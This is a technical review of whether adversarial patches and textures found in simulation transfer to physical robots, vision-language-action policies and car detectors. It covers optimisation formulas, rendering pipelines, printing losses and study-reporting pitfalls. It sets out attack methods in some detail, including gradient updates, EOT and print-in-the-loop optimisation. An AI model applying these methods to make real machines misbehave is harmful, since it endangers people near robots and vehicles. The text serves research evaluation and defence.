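# Whether adversarial attacks found in simulation transfer to real robots and vehicles

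## Deciding what a claim of transfer means

An adversarial attack on a robot or a self-driving vehicle is a change to what the machine's sensors pick up, designed to make the machine act wrongly. The attacker might lay a printed square on a table, wrap a bottle in an odd pattern, or alter the images on their way from the camera to the computer. Researchers usually craft and test such attacks in a simulator, a program that imitates the machine and its surroundings, and then argue that real machines are at risk too. They call that last step transfer, but they use the word for several different findings, some of which involve no real machine.

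The attack targets the policy, the learned program that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions such as steering or arm movements. Some policies are small networks that steer a toy car from a single camera. Others are vision-language-action (VLA) models, large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, a publicly available VLA model that several research teams have attacked, outputs seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

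An adversarial patch is a flat printed or displayed pattern, optimised to make a policy or detector err when the patch is in view. An adversarial texture covers the surface of a three-dimensional object, so it works from several sides. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on a simulated gripper with a wrist camera. At viewing angles below 10 degrees, the patch drew the gripper towards it in 73% of runs, and the textured object did so in 78%. Between 60 and 70 degrees, the figures were 15% and 40%.

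Attackers make patches and textures in much the same way. They choose a loss, a number that falls as the policy does more of what they want, and compute how a small change in each pixel's colour would alter it. The collection of these sensitivities is the gradient, g. Lee and colleagues then update the texture T by

T ← clip( T − η · g / ‖g‖, 0, 1 )

where η sets the size of the step and "clip" keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. Their loss falls mainly as the gripper points at, and moves towards, a mustard bottle that carries the texture, when its job is to reach a soup can. Ten thousand such steps took about five hours on one graphics card. They average g over many viewpoints, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), and they obtain it from a differentiable renderer, software that turns a described scene into an image and also shows how each pixel depends on the texture.

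Computing g directly requires the victim's internals, which is white-box access. A black-box attacker lacks them and has two options. One is to send the victim images and instructions and observe the actions it returns, as in the black-box setting of *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), which presents a patch attack on VLA models. The other is to optimise the patch on a surrogate, a policy the attacker does have, and hope that it also works on the victim. Researchers call this transfer too, and "transferable" in a paper's title usually means that a patch optimised on one policy works on another, often with both policies in simulation. Lee and colleagues optimised a texture against a policy built on one vision network (ResNet18). It captured the gripper in 79% of simulated runs against that policy and in 57% against a policy built on another network (Inception-v3).

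Tests can also be open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the researcher feeds recorded images to the policy and scores each output separately. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the machine and so change what it sees next. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) argue in *Mind the Gap!*, a study of self-driving software, that errors on single images are a poor guide to failures on the road, because each steering decision affects later images and decisions.

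The usual score for a closed-loop attack is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of runs in which the machine fails its task under attack. The targeted rate counts only runs that end as the attacker chose, so it is never higher than the ASR. Both need to be reported with the benign failure rate, the share of runs that fail without an attack.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), lists safety, cost, repeatability and speed as reasons to use a simulator. Simulation is faster because one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. The obstacles to physical testing are worse for full-size cars. Stocco and colleagues describe testing them at their limits as costly, hazardous and beyond most university departments. Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Talk Proposal*, had made adversarial stop signs and T-shirts by repeatedly designing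 a pattern, producing it and trying it outdoors or in the lab. They turned to the driving simulator CARLA partly to shorten that cycle.

The drawback of working in simulation is the sim-to-real gap, which is all the differences between a simulator and the physical world that change how a policy behaves. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy trained in simulation can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. An optimiser searching for a harmful texture can presumably do the same. It may settle on a pattern that depends on a quirk of the renderer's shading and would be harmless when printed. Attacks found in simulation therefore need evidence of transfer, and it matters which kind of evidence a study has.

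### Four findings that share a name

The most direct evidence is transfer of the artefact, meaning that the same patch, texture or object that worked in simulation also works on the physical machine. Lee and colleagues tested for this by optimising textures for a cube and a cylinder in the simulator, making the objects, and placing them in front of a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. Printing, room lighting, the real camera or the real arm could have made the attack fail. Someone worried about a malicious object in a warehouse needs this kind of evidence.

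A different claim is that outcomes agree, meaning that simulated and physical tests of the same kind of attack give the same result, even if researchers optimised the attack separately for each. Stocco and colleagues trained each of three steering network designs twice, once for a small physical car and once for its digital twin (a simulated copy of the car and its track). They computed each network's attack from that network's own training images, so they never tested a perturbation from one setting in the other. If the results had agreed throughout, the study would have shown that simulation can warn of a type of weakness, but not whether any particular pattern from the simulator would affect the real car. Likewise, disagreement between separately optimised attacks is only weak evidence that a particular pattern would fail to transfer.

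In a real-to-sim test, researchers optimise a patch on recorded images from real robots and then try it on a policy in a simulator. If the attack works, that is some evidence that the patch exploits something common to real and rendered images rather than just a quirk of the renderer. But the test doesn't involve printing the patch, filming it with a physical camera or moving a physical arm.

The last kind of test is print-and-photograph, in which a digital pattern is printed and a camera records it, but no machine acts on the images. Cornelius and colleagues printed a T-shirt that made an object detector report its wearer as a bird with 98% confidence. In the same picture, the detector recognised someone without the pattern as a person with 99% confidence. When they put the pattern on a pedestrian in CARLA, it still produced a bird, but only from a limited set of camera positions and orientations.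 The photograph had shown that the pattern survived printing, but gave little indication of what would happen as a car drove past. To get an attack that worked from more positions and orientations, they had to optimise a new pattern, covering the whole shirt, inside the simulator.

### Pixels in the image and objects in the scene

A second distinction cuts across all four findings. Some attacks change the camera's output and others change the scene in front of the camera.

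Stocco and colleagues add a faint pattern to every frame before the steering network receives it. To do this on a working car, an attacker would need control of the software between the camera and the network, and anyone with that much control has simpler options. Patch studies often edit the image in a similar way, even though they describe the patch as a printed square. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, use a mask to replace the pixels in one region of the image and leave the rest unchanged. Their patch measures 50 by 50 pixels on a frame of 224 by 224, about 5% of the picture. A square pasted this way does not shrink as the camera backs off, and it covers the robot's arm when the arm passes through that part of the image, whereas the arm would hide a printed square lying on a table. The team randomly varies the patch's position, skew and rotation during optimisation,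 which imitates some effects of viewpoint but does not tie the patch to any place in the room.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) place the patch in the simulated scene, as a flat 25 cm square under one of the objects that the robot must handle. The simulator's renderer draws the patch in each frame with correct perspective and with other objects in front of it. The patch's effect depends heavily on its location. One policy, FastWAM, completed 35% of its tasks with the patch under the relevant object, but between 76% and 85% with the same patch at three other spots on the table.

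This models a printed patch better than pasted pixels do, but it is still a model. Liu and colleagues call their attack physical, though every success rate in the main text of their paper comes from a simulator. They also printed the patches and write that these disrupted a real robot, but they leave the details to a supplement. In this literature, "physical" can mean that an attack exists as a real object, that it follows the rules of perspective, or that somebody could in principle print it.

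### A column headed "physical"

"Physical" can also refer to the origin of the training images, and this sense is the easiest to misread. Lu and colleagues divide their main results table into "Simulated" and "Physical" halves. One of the victim models, a version of OpenVLA, completes 98.25% of its tasks without an attack. Under their patch, it completes 5.75% in the simulated half and 40.25% in the physical half. "Physical" here describes where the training images came from, so the second figure does not mean that a real arm failed about 60% of the time.

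The runs in both halves of the table were simulated, with no real arm involved. Their tasks belong to LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop manipulation named in the table's caption. The success rates without attack are identical in the two halves, suite by suite (99, 99, 98 and 97%), which would be likely if the same simulated runs were printed twice and unlikely if one half came from a laboratory. An appendix table with the same two headings is captioned as giving results "on LIBERO simulation", and the accompanying text describes "physical to simulation" transfer. The halves differ in the data used to optimise the patch. For the physical half, the team used BridgeData V2, a collection of some 60,000 recorded movements of real robots, and a surrogate trained on the same recordings, which makes these real-to-sim tests. The paper's hardware runs are a handful of qualitative trials in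 another appendix.

The label seems to have misled even Lu and colleagues, who use it. They attribute the attack's weaker effect in the physical columns to real footage being more cluttered and noisy, which is plausible. They also say that smoothed trajectories and mechanical redundancy can partly absorb a bad decision on a real robot, which may be true but cannot explain a difference between two sets of simulated runs.

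They took their headings from Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), whose *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* also supplied their baselines. That paper has a "Physical" setting, which again uses patches made from BridgeData V2 and scored in LIBERO, and a separate "Real-world" setting, which uses an actual arm. The distinction matters because one version of the paper's strongest attack caused failure in 100% of the "Physical" runs, while the attack's reported success rate on the arm was a little over 43%.

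Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, ran the same sort of test but called it real-to-sim, a name much less likely to be misread. Their patch, made from BridgeData V2, raised the average failure rate across 12 simulated victims from about 13% to 63.68%, with individual rates ranging from 11.4% to 100%. They also re-ran the attack that had scored 100% for Wang and colleagues, against OpenVLA models prepared for the same four groups of LIBERO tasks, and it caused failure in only 28 to 49% of runs. Differences in how long each team optimised the patch, or where they pasted it, might explain the gap. Whatever the cause, a real-to-sim figure is sensitive to details of the set-up even before any hardware is involved.

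### What to ask of a study

To sort a study into one of the kinds above, a reader first needs to know which pattern or object the researchers moved, from where, and to where. The methods section or a table caption usually states this, and the abstract is a less reliable source.

It also matters whether the victim had the same weights (the learned numbers inside the network) in simulation and in the physical world. If it did not, a change in failure rate mixes the effect of the physical world with the effect of attacking a different policy. Stocco and colleagues say plainly that they trained separate networks. Other papers are less clear about this. Lu and colleagues present their appendix table as white-box, with victim and surrogate identical, but in the table's physical half the surrogate learned from real recordings and the victims are models adapted to LIBERO. Lee and colleagues optimised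 their textures against a policy for a free-floating simulated gripper and tested them on a Fetch robot, but they do not state whether the Fetch ran the same weights.

A claim of transfer also depends on what counted as failure. Lee and colleagues count the gripper as having reached an object if it comes within 10 cm of it and no other object is closer. A run that ends near neither object counts toward the attack success rate (ASR) but not the targeted rate. In LIBERO, a run fails if the task is incomplete at the time limit, so a slow robot can get the same score as a dangerous one. Some authors also measure how far the policy's output strays from the correct action, but larger deviations can come with fewer failures. In one of the attacks by Wang and colleagues, patches made from real footage produced larger deviations than patches made in simulation (26.9% of the possible maximum, against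 14.5%) but caused fewer failures in the simulator (70.7%, against 89.7%).

Finally, a claim of transfer should report how often the policy fails without the attack. OpenVLA fails about 46% of LIBERO's long tasks in the benign runs of Wang and colleagues, so an ASR of 60% there would be a modest result. Lee and colleagues deal with this problem in simulation by starting only from positions in which the unattacked policy succeeds, but their table of physical results doesn't include runs without the adversarial object. Controls should also include a patch that hasn't been optimised, because any bright square in an unfamiliar place may confuse a policy. Liu and colleagues tested this with a patch of random colours. FastWAM's success on the long tasks fell from 93% to 42% under the random patch and to 9% under the best optimised one, so well over half of the drop required no optimisation. The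 random patch had almost no effect on a second policy, LaWAM, on some groups of tasks and lowered its average success from 99% to 92%, so each policy needs its own control run.

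## Checking whether the attack survives rendering, printing and the camera

An adversarial texture starts as a grid of colour values and reaches the policy as a different, usually coarser grid. The optimiser's renderer wraps the texture around a shape and shades it, often with very simple lighting. If the researchers then test it in a driving simulator, a game engine renders it again with its own sun, shadows, fog and surface materials. In a physical test, a printer or screen reproduces the texture but can match only some of its colours, and lamps or daylight tint it. The camera's lens then blurs the image, its sensor adds noise and clips whatever is too bright, and software shrinks the frame to the size the policy accepts, for instance 224 by 224 pixels.

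Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the physical part of this chain as

y = f( c( p(T), e ) )

The printer p turns the texture T into an object, the camera c records that object in its surroundings e, and the victim network f produces the output y. An attacker can compute gradients through the network but not through the printer or camera, and modelling them exactly is rarely feasible.

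Most measurements of how much rendering, printing and the camera weaken an attack come from tests on object detectors, networks that draw labelled boxes around the things in a picture. Researchers usually score detectors on one image at a time, so these results are open-loop. If a texture no longer disturbs a detector after printing, it probably won't disrupt a robot that relies on one. But a texture that still disturbs the detector won't necessarily make the robot fail, since a robot can miss an object in some frames and still finish its task.

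### Why game engines give no gradients, and what stands in for them

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine. Unreal renders images quickly but doesn't record how each pixel depends on the texture, so an optimiser can't work backwards from the pixels to the texture. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, July 2026) points out that the same is true of the other simulators built on Unreal, and presents a system for optimising and testing attacks in Unreal scenes.

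Early attackers did not use gradients from the renderer. One team created a car texture called CAMOU by training a separate network to imitate rendering and detection together, then optimising the texture against that network. Another team evolved textures with a genetic algorithm. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested both textures on cars in CARLA against YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and found them little better than a camouflage pattern that nobody had optimised. The paper reports average precision, which is close to 100% when the detector finds the cars and draws few false boxes, so a lower score means a stronger attack. YOLOv3 scored 91% on plain cars, 59% with the CAMOU texture, 58% with the evolved texture and 60% with the unoptimised camouflage.

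The easiest way to get a gradient is to paste the pattern onto rendered frames. In the usual procedure, as Phute and colleagues describe it, the simulator renders the scene with a plain green rectangle where the patch should go, and a script finds the rectangle's corners and warps the patch to fit over it. The warp is simple arithmetic on pixels, so gradients pass through it. But an error of a couple of pixels in locating the corners makes the patch look different from one frame to the next, which would not happen with a printed patch, and the scene's lighting does not affect the pasted pixels. Phute and colleagues conclude that tests on pasted frames overestimate attacks and underestimate defences.

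That conclusion rests on how the procedure works, and an experiment by Xu and colleagues supports it. They ran a standard patch attack, with no limit on how garish the patch could be, on 20 CARLA scenes and used Unreal to render the finished patches into the scenes. The detector's average precision fell only from about 45% to 39%. When they included Unreal's output in the optimisation loop and kept the other settings the same, it fell to 0%. The standard attack was weak because its patches had been optimised for something other than Unreal's output, not because Unreal's rendering protects the detector.

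Neural renderers are a second stand-in. Suryanto and colleagues trained a network on 50,625 CARLA images to apply a given texture to a car in a picture while keeping the shadows and reflections. Its pictures of cars in 50 random colours came very close to CARLA's (a structural similarity of 0.985, where 1 means identical). Because the renderer is a network, it supplies gradients. But it learned from CARLA's images, so it presumably repeats whatever CARLA's engine, Unreal, gets wrong about sunlight on paint.

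The third option is hybrid rendering, in which only the adversarial object is differentiable. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, build each training image from two pictures of the same car, taken from the same angle:

I = I_d · P + I_p · (1 − P)

I_d comes from a simple differentiable renderer and I_p from CARLA, whose physically based rendering imitates how light reflects off materials. The mask P is 1 on the body panels that carry the texture and 0 everywhere else. The detector therefore receives an image with a realistic street, windows and wheels, while the gradient flows only through the panels. However, the texture still gets the simple renderer's lighting, even though reflections would matter on those panels.

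Xu and colleagues mix the two renderers in another way that avoids this:

I = r(T) + stop[ c(p(T), e) − r(T) ]

Here r is the simple renderer, and "stop" makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant. The two r terms cancel, so the detector receives exactly the frame that Unreal produced, and the simple renderer contributes only the gradient. The direction of each step is approximate, but the optimiser evaluates the result on Unreal's actual output. Every step requires a full Unreal render. They tried this only on flat rectangles and left combining it with varied viewpoints for later, so the 0% holds for the views the patches were tuned to.

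### Averaging over conditions, and what the average leaves out

EOT, which averages an attack's effect over many random conditions, is the standard remedy for not knowing the exact ones. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, spell out its parts. With the sign arranged so that a lower loss means a stronger attack, the objective is

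T* = argmin over T of E[ ℓ( f( g( x, a(T), s ) ) ) ]

where x is a camera frame, a is a random change of appearance (brightness, contrast, noise), s is a random position and size, g puts the altered patch into the frame, f is the victim and ℓ is the loss. E stands for the average over all the random draws.

Domain randomisation of appearance serves the same purpose inside the simulator. Instead of altering the patch's pixels, the researcher moves the sun, the camera or the car and renders the scene again. This matters for lighting, because moving the sun puts a highlight on one door and a shadow on the next, whereas a random brightness factor changes every pixel of the patch together. Liu, Yan and colleagues placed their car at 80 spots in eight CARLA towns and photographed it from four distances and five elevations.

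Nesti and colleagues found that EOT weakened patches pasted onto photographs but strengthened patches rendered in a simulator. They attacked segmentation networks, which label every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and scored them by the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. On street photographs, a network called BiSeNet scored 0.63 with a random patch, 0.45 with an EOT patch and 0.39 with a patch made without EOT. The team then made new patches for three billboards in CARLA and rendered them in Unreal. Across three networks and the three billboards, patches made without EOT lowered the score by at most 0.02 compared with a random patch, while EOT patches lowered it by 0.01 to 0.10.

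The method that looked strongest on pasted frames had almost no effect in the simulator. The team made new patches for the simulator test and retrained the networks on CARLA images, so the results compare methods rather than track one patch across both tests. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to distrust a ranking of attacks based only on pasted patches.

Averaging covers only the alterations and ranges the researcher chose. Random shifts and scalings don't include the slant of a billboard seen from the road. When Nesti and colleagues replaced them with the correct perspective for each frame, BiSeNet's score at the first billboard fell from 0.36 to 0.31. An attack can also work well on average yet never work from some views. And because each alteration is drawn independently, averaging doesn't capture how a moving machine's sequence of views depends on its speed, its delays and its own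 earlier decisions.

Adding more randomness does not always make an attack much more effective. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) added random colour changes while optimising patches to fool traffic-sign detectors. One detector missed 15.4% of patched signs without the colour changes and between 15.5% and 16.1% with them.

### What textures lose between one renderer and the next

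Suryanto and colleagues give the clearest stage-by-stage comparison. They scored four car textures, each in the pipeline that had produced it, and then rendered each one in Unreal on the same model of car. DAS, which covers part of the car, and FCA, which covers all of it, are earlier attacks that use an older differentiable renderer. DTA is an earlier neural-renderer attack from some of the same researchers, and ACTIVE is their new one. The figures are YOLOv3's average precision on the car, in per cent.

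| Texture | In its own pipeline | Drawn by Unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | – | 99.57 |
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 |

All four lost strength, and FCA lost the most. Its effect, measured against the plain car, shrank from 48 points to 7. Suryanto and colleagues attribute this to glare. Unreal gives the car a metallic finish, and reflections cover most of the DAS and FCA patterns. The renderer used to design those patterns could not show reflections. DTA allowed for lighting but projected its pattern inaccurately onto curved panels.

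These results call for some caution because the researchers were testing their rivals' textures, though their own texture also became less effective. Their wider test, which used many camera positions, is more informative. When Unreal rendered the cars, YOLOv3 scored 77% with the FCA texture and 89% with DAS, but 70% with a random pattern, so both optimised textures hid the car less well than the random one.

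Phute and colleagues ran a similar check on CAMOU, FCA and a later texture called RAUCA, using a newer version of Unreal and a detector called DETR. Only their own texture had been optimised against DETR, so the results for the other three reflect the change of detector as well as any effect of the change of engine. They applied each texture to an Audi and, without altering it, varied the weather while a raised camera stayed still, then varied the camera's path at noon in clear weather. On their scale, a plain car scores 1.00 in all nine weather and lighting conditions.

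The reported outcome is that every attack weakened, and the results from the moving-camera paths support this. RAUCA's score was 0.00 in all nine conditions with the still camera, but rose to 0.55 in a flyover, 0.59 in a close orbit and 0.49 in a wide orbit. On the same paths, FCA scored 0.82, 0.76 and 0.86, CAMOU scored 0.76, 0.70 and 0.97, and a random pattern scored 0.64, 0.70 and 0.95. Only RAUCA did better than the random pattern on all three.

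The results also varied with weather and light. FCA failed completely at clear noon (1.00) and almost completely in light rain (0.98), yet it hid the car completely at dusk and at night. CAMOU failed at noon and in fog but also worked in the dark. However, the random pattern also brought the score down, to 0.10 at dusk, 0.00 at night and 0.03 in heavy rain. In those conditions DETR could find a plain car but missed one with almost any busy paint job, so a low score there is not evidence that the optimisation survived.

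Researchers can also miss the effect of weather if they optimise the attack afresh for each condition. In a separate sweep of 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack algorithm, Phute and colleagues optimised each texture in the same weather they tested it in, and weather made no significant difference. Camera path mattered, with attacks succeeding in 78% of cases with a still, raised camera and 20% with a flyover. The object mattered too, as every attack on traffic lights succeeded and every attack on fire hydrants failed. An attacker can't repaint a car each time the weather changes, so testing a fixed texture in changing weather is a better guide to a physical attack. The team rightly excluded the 14 combinations in which the detector missed the object even without an attack.

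Perhaps a simple digital test could still serve as a rough predictor, with every score somewhat inflated but in the right order. Hingun and colleagues looked for such a relationship and found none. Their benchmark contains 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs. For each sign they worked out how a patch stuck to it would be foreshortened, and estimated its lighting from the sign's own pixels as

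relit patch = α · patch + β

with α for contrast and β for brightness. They chose these methods by comparing rendered patches with 44 pairs of photographs, which showed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. The simple test they compared it with uses a clean drawing of a sign, rotated by up to 15 degrees and dropped at random onto a background.

With a patch 10 inches square, the attack success rate against a detector called Faster R-CNN was 73% in the simple test and 39% in the realistic one. Against YOLOF, it was 89% and 39%. YOLOF therefore looked more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN in the simple test, but about equally vulnerable in the realistic one. The gap between tests was largest for a version of YOLOF that had undergone adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images. The success rate against that version was 73% in the simple test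 and 13% in the realistic one. Success on one type of sign in the simple test also did not predict success on that type in the realistic test.

Those figures compare patches that the team optimised separately for each test. The team also tried some patches made for one test on the other, which is closer to transfer of the artefact. Patches made on the drawings fooled the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN 44% of the time on drawings but 2.7% of the time on the photographed signs. Patches made on the photographs fooled it only 5.1% of the time, so most of the loss came from the harder test rather than from a mismatch between the patch and its setting.

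Lighting accounts for a good part of the drop in attack success. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting step, the success rate rose by 23 points against YOLOF and by 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective mattered less. The benchmark is still digital, and its lighting parameters, α and β, apply to the whole patch, so it can't represent a highlight that washes out one corner.

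### Printed colours and real light

Attackers often try to allow for the printer in advance with a non-printability score, which penalises each pixel by its distance from the nearest colour on a list that the printer can reproduce. Nesti and colleagues combined one with a smoothness term that penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. Suryanto and colleagues kept the formula but filled the list with colours common in the background, which makes a car less conspicuous but doesn't account for the printer's limits. Attackers can also learn the colour change from data, as one team did for screens seen by robot cars.

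Without such precautions, an attack can lose most of its effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) used two off-the-shelf attacks at their default settings to make patches for five objects, including a cup, a stop sign and a car. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 on the clean objects, 0.66 with the patch added digitally, and 0.90 with the same patch printed and stuck on. The printed patches caused less than a quarter of the drop that the digital ones did, even with a printer that costs about $35,000 and the camera half a metre away.

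They blame colour mismatch and sensor noise, and report that 99% of a patch's pixels changed when they printed it. But photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart also differed in 78% of their pixels, so the 99% figure overstates the effect of printing. The size of the change is more informative. On a scale of 0 to 255, the largest change in any pixel averaged about 221 after printing and about 75 between two photographs of the same scene.

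Faint patterns survive printing less well than bold ones, because a small error in the ink can be larger than the pattern itself. Xu and colleagues altered six photographs by at most 4 units out of 255 per colour value, too little for a person to notice. The classifier recognised five of the six clean images and none of the altered files. When the researchers printed the altered images on an office laser printer and photographed them with a phone, the classifier recognised three of the six.

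They then put the printer and camera into the optimisation loop, using the formula given earlier with the identity function in place of r. At each step they printed the images, photographed them, computed the loss on the photographs and adjusted the files. Under the same limit of 4 units, the classifier recognised none of the new prints but three of the six digital files. The patterns tuned for print had become weaker as digital files, so a digital score can be too low for a pattern that works in print, as well as too high for one that doesn't. The experiment used only six images and one printer, but it shows that how much effectiveness an attack loses in printing isn't a fixed property of the attack.

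Biton and colleagues reached a similar result with a projector, which can change a pattern without reprinting it. YOLOv3 recognised a stop sign with confidence 1.00 and a 33 cm car with 0.96 when they carried printed patches. Projected patches, optimised on camera images of the scene, lowered these to 0 and 0.16. The comparison is confounded because a projector also lights the whole scene. The effect also depended on the surface, with the projected patch reducing the detector's confidence to zero on white cups but by less than half on blue ones.

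Some adversarial textures still work after printing. Suryanto and colleagues printed two 1:10 models of a Tesla Model 3, one plain and one with their texture. YOLOv3's average precision was 91% on the plain car and 9% on the textured one. For YOLOv7, a newer detector that the optimiser had not used, the figures were 95% and 49%. In CARLA, the same two detectors had scored 20% and 42% on textured cars. The texture therefore worked about as well on the physical model as in simulation, although the two tests used different pictures. The physical test also had no third model with a random pattern, which matters because random paint did well in the simulators.

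### A 1:20 model car, with and without the hybrid renderer

In May 2025, Liu, Yan and colleagues did include a random pattern, and they tested whether hybrid rendering itself made the difference. They optimised a texture for a Chevrolet Impala against Faster R-CNN, printed it flat, stuck it to a 1:20 model on a turntable and filmed a full rotation with a phone. They repeated the test with a texture from the differentiable renderer alone. The figures are the percentage of frames in which each detector found the car.

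| Detector | Plain car | Random pattern | Differentiable renderer only | Both renderers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8 | 81.8 | 50.0 | 9.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 44.3 | 78.4 | 1.1 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 95.5 | 77.3 | 70.5 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 69.3 | 39.8 | 20.5 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 45.5 | 31.8 | 12.5 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 70.5 | 28.4 | 14.8 |

Against Faster R-CNN, the random pattern had no effect, the simple renderer's texture cut detections to 50%, and the hybrid's cut them to 9%. The hybrid's texture also did better against the other five detectors. YOLOv3 even found the car more often with the simple renderer's texture than with no texture.

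The SSD row shows that simulated results can be misleading for a detector the attacker did not target. In simulation, the hybrid texture had an 87% success rate against SSD, close to its 90% against Faster R-CNN. On the model car it barely worked against SSD, which an average over detectors would have hidden.

Mounting mattered as much as rendering. A flat print has to bend around curved panels, so Liu, Yan and colleagues adjusted the mapping between the flat sheet and the car's surface to limit stretching. Without that adjustment, Faster R-CNN found the car in 45.5% of frames, though the distortions were hard to see by eye. Mounting also complicates their comparison with other teams' textures, such as FCA (68% on Faster R-CNN) and DAS (77%). Those textures had no flat layout, so the team printed rendered pictures of the car and cut out the textured parts, which probably weakened the attacks.

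The physical test probably used only 88 frames, because every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/88, and neighbouring frames of a turning car are far from independent. The team seems to have printed each texture once and tested it on one car. The gap between 44 frames and 8 is unlikely to be chance, but the result covers only two prints under one set of lamps. The high miss rates without an attack also matter. DINO, for example, failed to detect the plain model car in 42% of frames.

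### How many pixels the camera gives the patch

A perfect print under perfect light still has to fit into the policy's input. For a simple pinhole camera, the focal length in pixels is half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. An image 224 pixels wide with a field of view of 60 degrees gives

F = 112 / tan 30° ≈ 194 pixels

A flat object facing the camera spans F × width / distance pixels. With F = 194, an 18 cm patch spans about 35 pixels at 1 m (194 × 0.18 / 1) and about 12 pixels at 3 m. Turning the patch 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width (cos 60° = 0.5), so at 1 m it is about 17 pixels wide and still about 35 pixels high.

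At 1 m each pixel covers about 5 mm of the patch, and at 3 m about 15 mm. Finer details blend together, so a chequerboard of 5 mm squares that looks sharp up close becomes flat grey at 3 m. Viewing the patch from the side reduces only horizontal detail, so vertical stripes merge once they are narrower than about a centimetre, while horizontal stripes half as wide may survive. A higher-resolution camera doesn't help if the software shrinks its frames to 224 pixels, and lens blur removes more detail.

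Lu and colleagues pasted a 50 by 50 pixel patch into frames of this size. With this camera, an 18 cm square would be 50 pixels wide only at a distance of about 70 cm. Their optimiser had 7,500 colour values to adjust (50 × 50 × 3). At 3 m, an 18 cm printed copy would control only about 430, each an average over many of the originals. An attack that needs all 7,500 would fail at that range, but one that relies on a few large blotches might still work. Random scaling during EOT and smoothness terms both push the optimiser towards blotches. Coarseness alone isn't enough, though, since the texture that Liu, Yan and colleagues made with only the differentiable renderer looked blurrier than the hybrid one and worked less well.

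In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) tested printed patches on a stop sign at different distances from the camera of a small robot car. They optimised the patches against one version of a detector and ran a smaller version on the car. At 30 cm, the largest patches filled about 14% of the picture and lowered the detector's confidence by 0.32 to 0.36, from 0.78 on the clean sign. At 90 cm, where the same patches would fill less than 2% of the picture, they lowered it by 0.004 to 0.013.

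Simply covering the sign caused much of the effect at close range. A plain white square the same size as the patches lowered confidence by 0.27 at 30 cm. At 60 cm, a black square lowered it by 0.15, more than any of the three optimised patches. The car and sign stood still during each 15-second recording, so the test did not include motion blur or a changing view.

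## Checking whether the attack survives the machine's motion

A patch that still fools the network through a real camera makes it output a wrong value, such as a steering angle that is off by 5°. The machine fails only if such errors last long enough, and push it consistently enough in one direction, that it can't recover. Tests in which the camera and sign are both stationary can't show whether that happens.

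### Why one bad frame rarely matters

A driving policy makes a new decision many times a second, so it can start to correct a mistake almost at once. The limit on how fast the steering can turn also reduces the harm. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, calculated the effect of one bad frame on OpenPilot, open-source software that detects lane lines in camera images and steers the car between them. On the cars they studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25° every 10 milliseconds. If a patch made OpenPilot command a 90° steering angle on a single frame, the steering would move only 1.25° before the next frame arrived, and a car at 45 mph would drift about 0.3 mm.

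An attacker needs steering errors in the same direction on many frames, and each error changes the next camera view. Sato and colleagues built this feedback into their optimiser. They start from a recording of the target road, convert each frame to a view from above and draw the patch on it. They then convert the frame back to the camera's view, run OpenPilot on it, calculate where its steering would take the car, and shift and rotate the next overhead view to match the car's new position. They count the attack as successful if the car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds, a typical driver's reaction time.

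With patches 12 m long, this method succeeded in 66% of 80 road scenarios, while patches optimised with EoT around a single frame succeeded in none. With 36 m patches, the success rates were 100% and 50% respectively. These differences don't isolate the effect of the car's motion, because the weaker method also used only one frame and the test calculated the car's path with the same motion model as the stronger method.

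Self-correction can even help the attacker. Sato and colleagues put a 70 m patch into a driving simulator and started the car from 18 different positions. Each time, the car first steered back towards the middle of the lane, then crashed after the patch took effect. Re-centring probably gave the car much the same view of the patch wherever it had started.

Software that runs after the detector can also compensate for its errors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size stop signs carrying patches from earlier attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car whose stop-sign detections dropped out at those rates. The car also had a tracker, which keeps an object on record for some frames after the detector stops detecting it.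 The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average, yet none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

The 71.2% is misleading because it is an average over nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector never found the clean sign either. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the clean sign is about 66%, so most of the attack's apparent success was the detector missing signs it would have missed anyway.

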